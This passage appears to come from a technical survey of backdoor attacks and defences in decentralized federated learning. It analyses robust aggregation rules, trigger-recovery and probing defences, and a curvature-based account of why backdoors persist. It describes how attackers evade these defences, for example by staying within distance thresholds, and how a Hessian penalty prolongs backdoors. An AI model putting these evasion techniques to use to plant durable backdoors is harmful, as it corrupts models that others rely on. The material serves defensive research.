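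That backdoor was probably easy to detect. Under plain averaging, it also raised the worst error rate to 90 per cent, the rate a ten-class model would have if it assigned every image to the attacker's class. An attack that damages the model this much is likely to produce updates far from honest ones. The study's adaptive attack takes BALANCE's rule into account, but it is untargeted. Against the stealthier backdoors in *BackDFL*, the worst peer's ASR under BALANCE was between 46 and 86 per cent in 11 of 12 tests.

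Fang and colleagues also prove that training under BALANCE converges, assuming among other things that the data are IID and that the honest peers stay connected once the malicious ones are removed from the graph. For ordinary neural networks, the proof bounds the average squared gradient. One term of the bound, 4γρψ(1 − *a*)/η, does not shrink with more training. Here ρ is the largest possible gradient and ψ the largest possible model length. With the settings used on MNIST, the term equals 2,000ρψ. The squared gradient cannot exceed ρ², so the bound is informative only if ρ is more than 2,000 times ψ. We could learn little about backdoors even from a tight bound, because it concerns the loss on ordinary data, which a good backdoor leaves low.

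An attacker who knows the rule can stay within the threshold. If a peer accepts ten neighbours and *a* is 0.5, one malicious neighbour can shift the peer's model by up to 1.5 per cent of its length in the first round and 0.55 per cent in the last. These shifts are small, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round.

A fixed schedule also takes no account of how different honest models really are. Bouchiha and colleagues therefore built ABALANCE, which sets the threshold from the distances the peer observes:

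τ_*t* = min(median(*d*) + σ, τ_*t*−1) / (1 + γσλ(*t*))

The values *d* are the distances from the peer's own model to the models it has received. Their spread, σ, is the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between each distance and the median distance. As training goes on, λ(*t*) grows and tightens the threshold.

Suppose a peer has four honest neighbours at distances 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and a malicious one at 4.0. The median is 1.4 and σ is 0.2. Before any tightening, the threshold is 1.6, so the peer accepts all the honest models and rejects the malicious one. If the attacker instead sends a model at distance 1.15, the median drops to 1.2 and σ to 0.1, which puts the threshold at 1.3. The peer then accepts the malicious model and rejects two honest ones. It may not easily recover, because the previous threshold caps the new one, so the threshold can never rise. ABALANCE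 was one of the two most consistent defences in *BackDFL*, but the IBA attack reached an ASR above 90 per cent against it on CIFAR-10.

### Clipping instead of rejecting

Rejecting a neighbour's model discards anything useful in it, whereas clipping keeps the model but limits its influence. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi devised self-centred clipping (SCCLIP). As Fang and colleagues describe it, a peer shrinks any received model that is longer than its own to the same length. This removes the benefit of sending an enormous model but does not hinder an attacker whose model has an ordinary length. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the worst peer's ASR under SCCLIP was 1 per cent on MNIST and 100 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

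Syros and colleagues clip updates, the changes that peers make to their models in a round. An update *U* longer than a limit *C* shrinks to length *C*:

*U* ← *U* / max(1, ‖*U*‖/*C*)

They first tried the same limit on every update, including the peer's own. A limit of 0.05 was too tight for the models to converge. At 0.25, ASR fell from 100 to 40 per cent, but accuracy also fell sharply. At 0.5 and 1, the attack did almost as well as with no defence. A limit small enough to restrain an attacker also stops a peer from learning from its own data.

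The defence clips neighbours' updates to a length of 0.1 and the peer's own to 1. If an attacker boosts an update of length 0.5 tenfold, the neighbour cuts it from 5 to 0.1, the same length it would have had after clipping without the boost. In a small-world network of 60 peers, with a tenth of them malicious and chosen by PageRank, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero after 200 rounds and clean accuracy was 96 per cent. On non-IID data with 5 per cent of peers malicious, the defence also brought ASR to about zero within 100 rounds, though accuracy rose more slowly.

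On CIFAR-10, Syros and colleagues left clipping off for roughly the first 50 rounds, an "agreement phase", because the peers' models were still so different that strict clipping could keep them from reaching a common starting point. They then contained the attack within 200 rounds, but on IID data it came from a single malicious peer that poisoned one image in 200 and did not boost its updates. An attacker who boosted updates during the unclipped rounds would have a much better opportunity. The researchers left attacks designed with the defence in mind to future work.

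The limits came from trial and error. When Biswas and colleagues ran two-limit clipping in their own network, the average ASR was still 25 per cent on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data and 58 per cent on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. They point out that the defence depends heavily on well-chosen limits but comes with no method for choosing them.

### Judging a model by its loss, or by the data behind it

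UBAR, by Guo and colleagues, also tests how well neighbours' models perform. A peer first discards the models furthest from its own, removing as many as it believes are malicious. It then evaluates the remaining models on its own data and averages only those with a lower loss than its own model. To discard the right number, the peer must know what share of its neighbours is malicious, which it normally doesn't.

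Bouchiha and colleagues found that the loss test helped little against backdoors, because the attacker trains its model to do well on ordinary inputs. The test can also exclude honest peers. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues gave each peer examples from only three digit classes. With no attacker present, the worst peer's error rate was 42 per cent under UBAR and 10 per cent under plain averaging. A peer that has just trained on three classes has a low loss on them, and neighbours' models that could help it recognise the other seven will rarely have a lower loss on those three.

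In *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, Sun, Liu and colleagues describe DFL-Dual, in which a peer tries to assess its neighbours' data without seeing them. The method adapts a known privacy attack that reconstructs training examples from gradients. For each neighbour, the peer creates inputs with random labels, then adjusts the inputs until training on them would change the model much as the neighbour's training did. The resulting synthetic dataset should resemble the neighbour's data in distribution without revealing individual examples. To compare any two neighbours, the peer adds the distance between their models to the distance between their synthetic datasets.

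For each neighbour, a participant splits the other participants into a near group and a far group. It picks the group whose models are closer in direction to its own and adds up the neighbour's distances to that group. It then divides this total by the same sum for itself to get the neighbour's "divergence rate". Finally, it splits everyone into two groups by divergence rate and averages the models in the group that better matches its own model.

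Sun, Liu and colleagues designed DFL-Dual for networks in which more than half of the peers are malicious and may outnumber a given peer's honest neighbours. A simple majority vote would fail there, so each peer uses its own model to choose which group to trust. The synthetic data also depend on what neighbours report about their training, such as the number of passes through the data, which a malicious peer can misreport. In *BackDFL*, DFL-Dual often worked on IID traffic-sign data, but A3FL and IBA reached ASRs of nearly 80 per cent when the data were uneven.

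### How ARGUS compares triggers

Biswas and colleagues released ARGUS in May 2026. It uses a feature unique to peer networks, which is that all of an attacker's neighbours see its model and can compare what they find.

When a peer receives a model from a neighbour, it checks the model for a backdoor. For each class, it looks for a small patch that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. The peer starts with the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels, which shows where a change would help most. It then adjusts the patch over several steps and tests it on a few of its own images, at most one per class in the experiments. If the best patch works often enough, the peer flags the model.

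Used alone, this step flags far too many honest models, because uneven data can make them look backdoored. On the most uneven CIFAR-10 data, peers that rejected every flagged model discarded 82 per cent of the models they received. The attack failed, but clean accuracy was 13 points lower than with a perfect defence.

Peer *i* therefore asks *j*'s other neighbours what they found. Each replies with the patch it recovered or says that it found nothing suspicious. If the backdoor is real, the patches should look alike, because everyone is recovering the same trigger. False alarms depend on each peer's own images, so they should produce unrelated patterns. Peer *i* rejects the model only if at least κ others report a patch similar enough to its own. This κ is a count, unrelated to the κ in BALANCE. The similarity measure compares the arrangement of the strongest pixels, so the patches need not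 match exactly. Biswas and colleagues set the cut-off before training by measuring the similarity of 10,000 simulated pairs of random patterns. For CIFAR-10 the cut-off was 0.42.

After enough consecutive rejections, *i* marks *j* as suspected and refuses its models by default. If further rejections follow within a set number of rounds, *i* evicts *j* permanently. Otherwise, *j* becomes trusted again.

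The main tests used 16 peers with three neighbours each. Two attackers knew the defence, vouched for each other and sent random patches to try to incriminate honest peers. The "perfect defence" in the table is given the attackers' identities and rejects only their models. All figures are averages over honest peers.

| Data | ASR, no defence | ASR, ARGUS | Clean accuracy, ARGUS | Clean accuracy, perfect defence |
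|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.25 | 78.0% | 6.9% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 72.4% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| FEMNIST | 99.8% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 46.9% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% |

These results are strong, and much of the accuracy comes from the comparison with neighbours, which cut the rejection rate on the most uneven data from 82 to 14 per cent. The final ASRs make individual decisions look more reliable than they were. On CIFAR-10, peers wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest models and accepted 20 per cent of malicious ones, so eviction has to limit how many chances an attacker gets. An attacker who alternated poisoned and clean models might avoid eviction, which requires consecutive rejections, although peers would still screen each poisoned model.

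ARGUS assumes that every peer has at least κ + 1 honest neighbours. With three neighbours each, κ can only be 1, because a κ of 2 would require all three to be honest. One dishonest witness could then in principle confirm a false alarm, though it would have to produce a patch resembling one that another peer derived from private images. The method also assumes that all attackers use the same small patch as their trigger. Biswas and colleagues say that semantic triggers fall outside its scope, so it offers no clear protection against the cough and sunglasses triggers described in the previous section.

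### Testing received models with private probes

*Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, March 2026) proposes a test in which an auditing peer runs each model it receives on inputs the attacker cannot predict and looks for odd behaviour. The test does not try to recover the trigger.

The auditor first tests the model on meaningless inputs, such as random tokens or a checkerboard of extreme pixel values. A clean model should give no class a high probability on these inputs, whereas a backdoored one may give the attacker's class a high probability. Each input's score is *C*(1 − *H*), where *C* is the highest probability the model gives to any class and *H* is the entropy of its output probabilities, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (all classes equally likely). A five-class model scores 0 if it spreads its probability evenly, and 0.64 if it puts 90 per cent on one class and splits the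 rest evenly. The auditor keeps the highest score over all the inputs it tests.

An attacker could train its model to be unsure about random inputs. Pan and Tang argue that this would leave a sharp boundary around the ordinary data, so the auditor also adds noise to the model's internal representation of a normal input and measures how much the answer changes. Lastly, it runs the model on 16 clean examples and checks whether a few neurons respond far more strongly than the rest. The reasoning is that a faint trigger can change the answer only if some large weights amplify it.

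The auditor then compares neighbours with each other. For each test it computes *z*, which is how far a neighbour's score is from the median, divided by the median absolute deviation. The neighbour's reward is exp(−(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃)), and its trust is a moving average of its rewards, starting at 0.5. The auditor averages only the models of neighbours whose trust is above 0.4, and leaves out its own.

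As written, this formula penalises honest neighbours harshly. By the definition of the median absolute deviation, at least half of the audited neighbours have a *z* of 1 or more on any test. A neighbour with exactly 1 on all three tests gets a reward of just 0.05, and repeated rewards that low would eventually bring its trust below the threshold.

Four of the 20 peers in the experiments were auditors. Pan and Tang placed them so that as many other peers as possible had a neighbouring auditor, and favoured hubs where the graph had them. Fewer than half of any auditor's neighbours could be malicious. The other peers did no testing and gave a weight of 0.5 to their own model, 0.45 to neighbouring auditors and 0.05 to everyone else. Training lasted 15 rounds, and the attackers disguised the size and direction of their updates to pass ordinary filters. With 30 per cent of peers malicious, the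 ASRs were as follows.

| Task | Graph | No defence | Auditors placed at random | Auditors placed by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | Scale-free | 59.4% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Medical text | Regular | 75.4% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Traffic signs | Scale-free | 59.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs | Regular | 72.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Clean accuracy under the designed placement was within two points of plain averaging on the text task and about six points higher than plain averaging on traffic signs. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and some varied a lot between runs. On the regular graph with traffic signs, random placement did slightly better than the designed placement when 10 or 20 per cent of peers were malicious.

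It is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from the probes. Sixteen of the peers give unaudited neighbours hardly any weight, which would hold back a backdoor regardless of how the auditors chose their models. The arrangement also assumes that auditors are honest and that the other peers know who they are. A compromised auditor would have great influence, and in a scale-free graph it would sit at a hub, a position that Syros and colleagues found most useful to an attacker. The attackers in these tests tried to evade filters based on distance and angle, not the probes. Although the exact probes are secret, an attacker who has read the paper would know what kinds to expect.

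### Few neighbours and a contaminated reference

Some of these weaknesses are specific to one method, but two others come from DFL itself. Bouchiha and colleagues ran the same attack with and without a server, using movement data from smartphones. SPP, a defence designed for servers, held ASR to about 20 per cent with a server, but ASR was close to 100 per cent in DFL. The researchers say this is because each peer sees only a few models and because the model it compares them with gradually becomes contaminated.

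A peer that compares only a few models may, by chance, receive most of them from attackers. Suppose four of 16 peers are malicious. A server that receives every peer's model always has three honest models for each malicious one. But if each peer has three neighbours and the attackers are placed at random in the graph, about 15 per cent of honest peers will have two or three malicious neighbours. The attackers can then control the median those peers compute, and those peers send the resulting models to others.

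More neighbours would help with this but would not solve the whole problem. In *BackDFL*'s standard network, each peer has ten neighbours and only three peers are malicious, so a peer's honest neighbours always outnumber the attackers, but backdoors still got through. Stealthy updates explain some of this, and contamination may explain more.

Under BALANCE, a contaminated peer can end up rejecting the clean models that could have pulled it back. Near the end of training, a peer whose model has length 10 accepts models within a distance of about 1.1. Suppose the backdoored model is 4 away from the clean ones. A clean peer rejects it. But if small, acceptable steps have already moved a peer's model a distance of 3 towards the backdoored one, it is only 1 away from the attacker's model and 3 away from its clean neighbours' models, so the peer accepts the attacker's model and rejects the clean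 ones.

The same thing can happen under any rule that treats the peer's own model as the standard. ABALANCE measures distances from that model, SCCLIP takes its limit from it, UBAR accepts only models with a lower loss, and DFL-Dual uses it to choose between groups. ARGUS and the private probes avoid this because they examine how a received model behaves. But auditors compare scores with those of other neighbours, so a backdoor that most neighbours share no longer stands out. Under ARGUS, an honest peer that has picked up the backdoor sends out models containing the real trigger, and its neighbours may correctly detect the trigger and permanently evict the peer.

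### After a poisoned model gets in

Better screening can keep more of a backdoor from entering a peer's model, but it cannot remove what the peer has already averaged in. Averaging with clean neighbours will dilute the backdoor, provided the peer still accepts their models. Clipping slows this recovery as well as the attack, because it limits how far any neighbour, clean or poisoned, can move the peer's model.

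The peer therefore needs a way to repair its own parameters without relying on a clean model to copy. It may have to repeat the repair for as long as contaminated models keep arriving. Each repair must also change the parameters fairly little, because a peer whose model moves too far from its neighbours' models may fail their distance tests and be cut off.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that future work could unlearn the backdoor using a trigger that several peers have confirmed. A peer could, for example, add the trigger to its own images and train on them with the correct labels. If nobody has recovered the trigger, the peer can train only on its ordinary data, which the backdoored model already classifies well.

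## Why a backdoor survives honest training

Clean training often gradually removes a backdoor, but some last for hundreds of rounds after the attacker has left. Sun and colleagues offered an explanation based on curvature when they developed FL-WBC, the defence for server-based systems mentioned earlier.

### The displacement an attack leaves behind

Imagine running the same training twice, with the same batches in the same order. In one run, the malicious participants attack. In the other, they train honestly. Sun and colleagues define the attack effect on parameters (AEP) at round *t* as the difference between the two models:

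δ_*t* = *w_t*(no attack) − *w_t*(attack)

With a server there is one global model, so δ is a single vector.

Now suppose that the attack stops and both runs continue with honest steps. Each step subtracts η times the gradient from the model, so δ changes by η times the difference between the two runs' gradients. If δ is small, that difference is roughly *H*δ, because the Hessian *H* describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. One honest step therefore gives

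δ ← δ − η*H*δ = (*I* − η*H*)δ

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Every further step multiplies δ by another factor of this kind, with *H* computed at the new parameters and on the new batch. At the end of the round the server averages the participants' models, which also averages their versions of δ.

If δ lies in the null space of *H*, then *H*δ = 0 and the clean data produce the same gradient in both runs, so an honest training step leaves δ unchanged. If this holds for every participant at every step, all of δ remains after the round.

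This is also why, in the screening test described earlier, taking the median could not undo the damage after the attackers had left. If every honest model is shifted by the same δ, their median is also shifted by δ.

### How fast steep and flat displacements fade

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss has a curvature of 2 in one direction and 0.01 in another. One honest step leaves 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 of a displacement in the steep direction and 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999 of it in the flat one.

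| Honest steps | Curvature 2 | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 100 | Under 0.001% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.001% | 36.8% | 100% |

An attack will usually move the model in both steep and flat directions of the loss, so a backdoor lasts only if the movement in the flat directions is enough to make it work.

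The decay also depends on the honest participants' learning rate. With η = 0.2, 13.5 per cent of the displacement in the direction of curvature 0.01 would remain after 1,000 steps, instead of 36.8 per cent. In a direction with no curvature, the learning rate would make no difference.

Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, found that honest participants' training settings strongly affect how long a backdoor lasts in systems with a server. In the original tests of A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, the honest participants' learning rate fell sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held it at 0.02 throughout, the number of rounds for which the backdoor stayed above a 50 per cent attack success rate fell by up to 79 per cent, although clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7 per cent. When they also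 tuned other settings, such as batch size and the number of passes through the data, they cut this lifespan by up to 98.6 per cent with a loss of 2.9 points in clean accuracy, without using any other defence.

This fits the formula if A3FL's backdoor depended on directions with at least some curvature. Lachnit and Karame suggest another reason, that well-chosen settings make a model generalise better, while an overfitted model is easier to backdoor. Both could be true. Either way, a backdoor's durability in a published test depends partly on how the honest participants trained.

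### Testing the explanation

Sun and colleagues checked whether *H*δ was small when an attack lasted. They used a server and 100 devices, five of them malicious, to train a Fashion-MNIST classifier. In each of ten attack rounds, they computed the global model with and without the attack, took the difference as δ, and multiplied it by the honest devices' Hessians from the next round. The average product had a size of 3.56 for the first attack, in round 5, and honest training quickly undid that attack. For the other nine attacks, the size was between 0 and 0.07, and their effects lasted until the next attack.

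These numbers fit the explanation, but they are hard to interpret without the length of δ, since a short δ gives a small product in any direction. A random displacement of the same length would be a useful comparison. It might also give a product close to zero, because most directions in a large network are nearly flat. The first attack also came earlier than the others, in round 5, when the model had barely begun to learn and its loss may have been steeper in general.

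A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed *H*δ deliberately. Sun and colleagues had the attackers add a penalty to their loss that pushed the sum of the entries of *H*δ towards zero. The size of the product fell from 3.56 to 1.06 in round 5, from 0.05 to zero in round 60, and from 0.07 to zero in round 67. The attacks in all three rounds lasted longer with the penalty. The penalty is crude because positive and negative entries can cancel out. The test also covers only one dataset and an attack without a trigger. Attackers could use the same penalty to make their changes last longer.

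If this explanation is right, an attack should also last longer when data is uneven (non-IID). A device with examples of only a few classes trains only some of the parameters, so its Hessian has more zeros and probably a larger null space. Sun and colleagues found that even in their Fashion-MNIST test, more than 60 per cent of the Hessian's entries were zero in most steps. When the attackers targeted ten images and the server used the median, the attack's effect on Fashion-MNIST took five rounds to disappear with IID data and seven with non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, it took six rounds with IID data and eight with non-IID data.

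When the attackers targeted a single image, the effect lasted more than ten rounds under the same rule. Sun and colleagues suggest that changing the answers to ten images takes up more of the parameter space, making the change harder to confine to flat directions. If so, their single-image results may overstate how long a backdoor would last, because a backdoor has to work on any input that carries the trigger.

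### Adding the averaging between peers

In DFL each peer *i* has its own model and therefore its own displacement, δ_*i*. Let *m_ij* be the weight that peer *i* gives to peer *j*'s model, including its own. If each peer takes one honest step and then averages, the displacements become

δ_*i* ← Σ_*j* *m_ij* (*I* − η*H_j*) δ_*j*

Each neighbour's training shrinks its displacement δ_*j* by a factor that depends on the curvature of its own loss, and averaging then combines the shrunken displacements. With several training steps per round, each δ_*j* is multiplied by one such factor per step before the averaging.

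This is a linear approximation, and researchers have derived similar formulas for purposes other than studying backdoors. *Diffusion Adaptation Strategies for Distributed Optimization and Learning over Networks* (Chen and Sayed, 2011) gives a recursion of the same form for the distance between each node's estimate and the best solution. *DICE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces how one peer's training data influence other peers' models when there is no server. For each path through the network, its formula multiplies the averaging weights along the path by a factor of (*I* − η*H*) for every peer that trains on the way.

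An example with three equally weighted peers shows what averaging does. Suppose the attacker has left, peer A's model is displaced by 1, and B's and C's models are clean. The peers take five honest steps per round with a learning rate of 0.1, and all three have the same curvature.

| Curvature | Displacement of each peer after one round | After four rounds | Sum over the three peers after four rounds |
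|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.332 | 0.327 | 0.980 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

With no curvature, one round of averaging gives each peer a third of the displacement, and nothing changes after that. The peers' displacements still sum to 1, so averaging has spread the displacement without removing any of it.

A third of the displacement may be too little to make the backdoor work, so averaging can still disable a backdoor that only a few peers carry. Averaging is much less effective once the backdoor has spread. If all three peers start with a displacement of 0.9 in the flat direction, their average is also 0.9.

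Where the displacement starts also matters when peers have different numbers of neighbours. If every peer takes a plain mean of its own model and its neighbours' models, a displacement with no curvature settles at an average over the whole network, weighted by each peer's number of neighbours plus one. A hub with 19 neighbours then counts ten times as much as a peer with one. This is one reason attackers placed at well-connected peers did better in the tests by Syros and colleagues.

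The formula also gives *s*, the share of a displacement that survives a round of honest training, which was missing from the earlier ring example. With 20 steps per round and a learning rate of 0.1, *s* is 0.012 in a steep direction with curvature 2 and 0.98 in a flat direction with curvature 0.01. A peer five links from the attacker would have less than a trillionth of the attacker's displacement in the steep direction, but 29 per cent of it in the flat one.

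Influence decays exponentially with every extra link along any single path, because each averaging weight is below one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that influence decays this way overall, but the number of paths also grows with distance. In a flat direction, the contributions of all the paths can add up to the full original displacement, as they do with the three peers. In their experiments, the formula's one-link version closely matched the measured influence, including on a ring of 32 peers. That version has no Hessian factor, so the experiments do not test the part of the formula that matters most for durability.

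### Where the approximation breaks down

The three peers in the table share the same curvature, but real peers have different models and data, so a direction that is flat for one may be steep for another. This difference can help the defenders. Suppose all three peers start with the same displacement, and its direction has no curvature for two of them and a curvature of 2 for the third. The third peer removes 67 per cent of its displacement each round and then shares the result. After four rounds, each model retains only 36 per cent of the original displacement. A displacement lasts in full only if its direction is flat for every peer that trains on it. Uneven data may therefore enlarge each peer's null space but make those spaces less likely to coincide.

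Real losses are also not quadratic, so the curvature changes as the parameters move. Chen and Sayed therefore replaced *H* with its average along the straight line between the two models, which makes the relation exact for a displacement of any length. A flat direction may become steep further out, so honest training may undo a large displacement more strongly than the local Hessian would imply. This matters most for attackers who boost their updates, because boosting makes the displacement larger.

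Chen and Sayed also assumed that all nodes share the same best solution and that each node's local loss, which can be computed from its neighbours' data as well as its own, curves upwards in every direction. Under these assumptions, which neural networks do not meet, every node reaches the best solution if there is no noise and the steps are small enough, so no displacement lasts.

The AEP is also only a proxy for the backdoor. Two training runs that start from slightly different parameters may end at different but equally good models, so δ could be large while the ASR is near zero. Sun and colleagues assume that success on the attacker's task depends mainly on δ and much less on how honest training has changed the rest of the model. There is little evidence for or against this assumption in DFL. Bouchiha and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied how local averaging and the shape of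 the network affect a backdoor's persistence.

### The curvature of the backdoor's own loss

A backdoor can also fade while δ stays the same. In their work on the Neurotoxin attack, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who sets a parameter to the value the backdoor needs. Honest participants then move it because their own task needs a different value. This effect depends on the gradient, not the curvature. If the honest loss along a parameter *v* were 3*v*, every honest step would move *v* by the same amount in both runs. The AEP would never shrink, but the model would soon be far from where the attacker left it, and the backdoor might stop working.

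Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that honest training changes most. To test whether the resulting backdoors also tolerate changes better, Zhang and colleagues measured the Hessian of the attacker's loss on the poisoned data, just after the attack ended. The Hessian's top eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along all mutually perpendicular directions. They ran these tests in federated learning with a central server. Sentiment140 is a set of tweets that the model labels as positive or negative.

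| | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | Sentiment140, ordinary attack | Sentiment140, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 899 | 210 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Trace | 2,331 | 668 | 0.097 | 0.027 |
| Lifespan in rounds | 116 | 405 | 278 | 416 |

Near a minimum, moving the parameters by a distance *d* raises the loss by about half the curvature times *d*². If honest training moved the CIFAR-10 model by 0.1 in the steepest direction, the backdoor's loss would rise by about 4.5 after the ordinary attack and by about 1.1 after Neurotoxin. For comparison, a model that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3.

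Zhang and colleagues' Hessians measure how much a given push damages the backdoor. The *H* in Sun and colleagues' AEP formula comes from honest participants' clean data and determines how strongly their training pushes a displacement back. A backdoor lasts longest when both values are low, but one can be low without the other. Neurotoxin's small eigenvalues are therefore no evidence that its backdoors lie in the null space of the honest loss.

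Some of Neurotoxin's other results fit the account based on honest curvature. The CIFAR-10 attack in the table used no trigger and mislabelled 512 images of one class as another. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ordinary version of this attack lasted 943 rounds. Each honest device there has fewer examples that bear on the attacker's task, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and so fewer that can add curvature to its loss.

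Backdoors also faded more slowly in GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, than in an LSTM, a smaller model with an older design. This may be partly because larger networks have more flat directions, but the two models also differ in design, and the attacks on them began at different times.

### Relying on honest training to absorb a backdoor

If most backdoors do fade eventually, enough honest training might serve as a defence. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (July 2026) studied how well this would work when a model's owner pays outsiders to train it. The owner picks one trainer at a time, and each trainer continues from the model the previous one returned. A share *p* of the steps goes to malicious trainers and the rest, *q* = 1 − *p*, to honest ones.

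Their model is a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Its states record how far the attackers have got in planting the backdoor and, once it works, how many honest steps in a row have followed. The injection lifespan τ is the number of malicious steps needed to plant the backdoor. The absorption lifespan π is the number of consecutive honest steps that it can survive, so π + 1 of them remove it. A malicious step before then resets the count. The expected time until the backdoor is gone is

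(1 − *q*^(π+1)) / (*p* · *q*^(π+1))

The attackers can then plant it again. This takes less time if an honest step leaves a half-planted backdoor intact than if the step erases it completely. Seddik and colleagues calculated the long-run share of time that the backdoor works under each assumption.

| Malicious share of steps | Lifespans | Honest steps erase partial progress | Honest steps leave it intact |
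|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | τ = 5, π = 10 | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 50% | τ = 10, π = 5 | 11.0% | 98.4% |
| 10% | τ = 5, π = 10 | 0.02% | 68.6% |
| 10% | τ = 10, π = 5 | 0.0% | 46.9% |

When 10 per cent of steps are malicious, the two assumptions give such different results that an owner cannot tell from the model alone whether absorption is enough.

The result also depends heavily on π, which depends partly on curvature. Suppose a backdoor stops working once its displacement has halved. With a learning rate of 0.1, it survives three honest steps in a direction of curvature 2 and 692 steps in a direction of curvature 0.01. In a direction with no curvature, honest training would never remove it, so the expected time to removal would be infinite.

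Seddik and colleagues then simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, who trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 10,000 steps. The attackers added a 3×3-pixel patch to 30 per cent of the images in their batches. Two malicious steps were enough to plant the backdoor, which then survived 27 honest ones. Absorption alone left the ASR at 99.5 per cent, as expected, because with half the steps malicious, the chance that any given 28 steps in a row are all honest is about one in 268 million.

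In another set of runs, the owner checked a random 10 per cent of the steps. A check had a 90 per cent chance of catching a malicious update, and when it did, the owner cut that trainer's selection weight by a fifth. The attack success rate fell to 7.2 per cent, clean accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, and training took 2.8 per cent longer.

The penalties probably contributed more to this result than absorption did. Rejecting the updates that the checks catch would, on its own, lower the share of successful malicious steps only from 50 to 45.5 per cent. The penalties keep reducing the attackers' share, and long runs of honest steps become likely only once that share is small.

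DFL has no owner who could do any of this. The peers all train at once, and none of them can decide who trains next or lower an attacker's chance of taking part across the whole network. The checks also require the owner to see the trainers' data, whereas peers keep their data private. Seddik and colleagues also assume that trainers do not know when training will end, since an attacker who knew could poison the last few steps and leave no time for absorption. They leave a version without a central owner to future work.

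## Changing curvature during local training

If honest training cannot remove a backdoor from flat directions of the loss, participants can try to change how they train. Sun and colleagues designed FL-WBC (White Blood Cell for Federated Learning) to do this by adding noise. *LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) instead adds a penalty to the training loss. Participants apply both corrections themselves, so both are natural candidates for DFL, but the researchers designed and tested them for systems with a server.

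### How FL-WBC adds noise

An honest device using FL-WBC splits each training step in two. It first takes an ordinary gradient step from its current parameters *w_i*:

ŵ_{*i*+1} = *w_i* − η*g_i*

It then adds noise to some of the parameters:

*w*_{*i*+1} = ŵ_{*i*+1} + η(*M* ⊙ Υ)

Υ contains one random number per parameter, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The numbers come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. *M* is a mask, equal to 1 for parameters that receive noise and 0 for the rest. A parameter receives noise if its score is no larger than its random draw, ignoring the sign:

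score = |(ŵ_{*i*+1} − *w_i*) − (*w_i* − *w*_{*i*−1})| / η ≤ |Υ|

The score compares the parameter's latest step with the one before. A gradient step is −η times the gradient, so the score is roughly how much that parameter's gradient has changed. Sun and colleagues take a small change as a sign of low curvature. The device adds no noise on the first batch of a round because it has no earlier step to compare.

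Suppose η is 0.01 and a parameter's last two steps were −0.0100 and −0.0102. The steps differ by 0.0002, so the score is 0.02. If the random draw is 0.05, the device adds noise, which moves the parameter by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. With the same draw, the device adds no noise to a parameter with a score of 0.6.

The mask changes at every step because it depends on new random draws. Sun and colleagues set *s* to 0.4 in several tests. At that setting, a draw exceeds 0.02 about 93 per cent of the time and 0.6 about 12 per cent of the time, so even parameters with high scores sometimes receive noise.

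Noise also raises the next score, because the algorithm compares the new step with the parameter's previous movement, including the noise. In the example, that movement was −0.0102 + 0.0005 = −0.0097. If the next gradient step is again −0.0102, the score is 0.05, although the gradient is unchanged. A parameter whose gradient never changes therefore receives noise in only about 63 per cent of steps.

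### What the score measures

Sun and colleagues treat the score as an approximation to the Hessian's diagonal, which holds each parameter's own curvature. But the change in gradient between two steps approximates the Hessian multiplied by the step the model just took, and this product can differ greatly from the diagonal.

The earlier two-parameter valley, with a curvature of 10 along *u* and 0.001 along *v*, shows one way the score differs from curvature. With a learning rate of 0.05, a step from *u* = 1 changes the gradient along *u* from 10 to 5, so the score is 5 and the device almost never adds noise. A step from *u* = 0.001 changes the gradient from 0.01 to 0.005, so the score is 0.005 and the device nearly always adds noise. The curvature along *u* is 10 in both cases. Once training has settled, the score can therefore be as low in steep directions as in flat ones.

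A flat direction can also appear sharply curved, because successive steps use different batches of data. A parameter's gradient may change from 0.3 to −0.2 with no curvature at all, which gives a score of 0.5. With *s* = 0.4, the parameter then receives noise only 17 per cent of the time.

The method also assesses each parameter separately, but a flat direction may involve several parameters. For example, if the loss is (*x* − *y*)², changing *x* and *y* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so training never undoes such a displacement. Yet the curvature along each parameter alone is 2. Starting from *x* − *y* = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes each gradient by 0.8, and each parameter then has only a 6 per cent chance of receiving noise.

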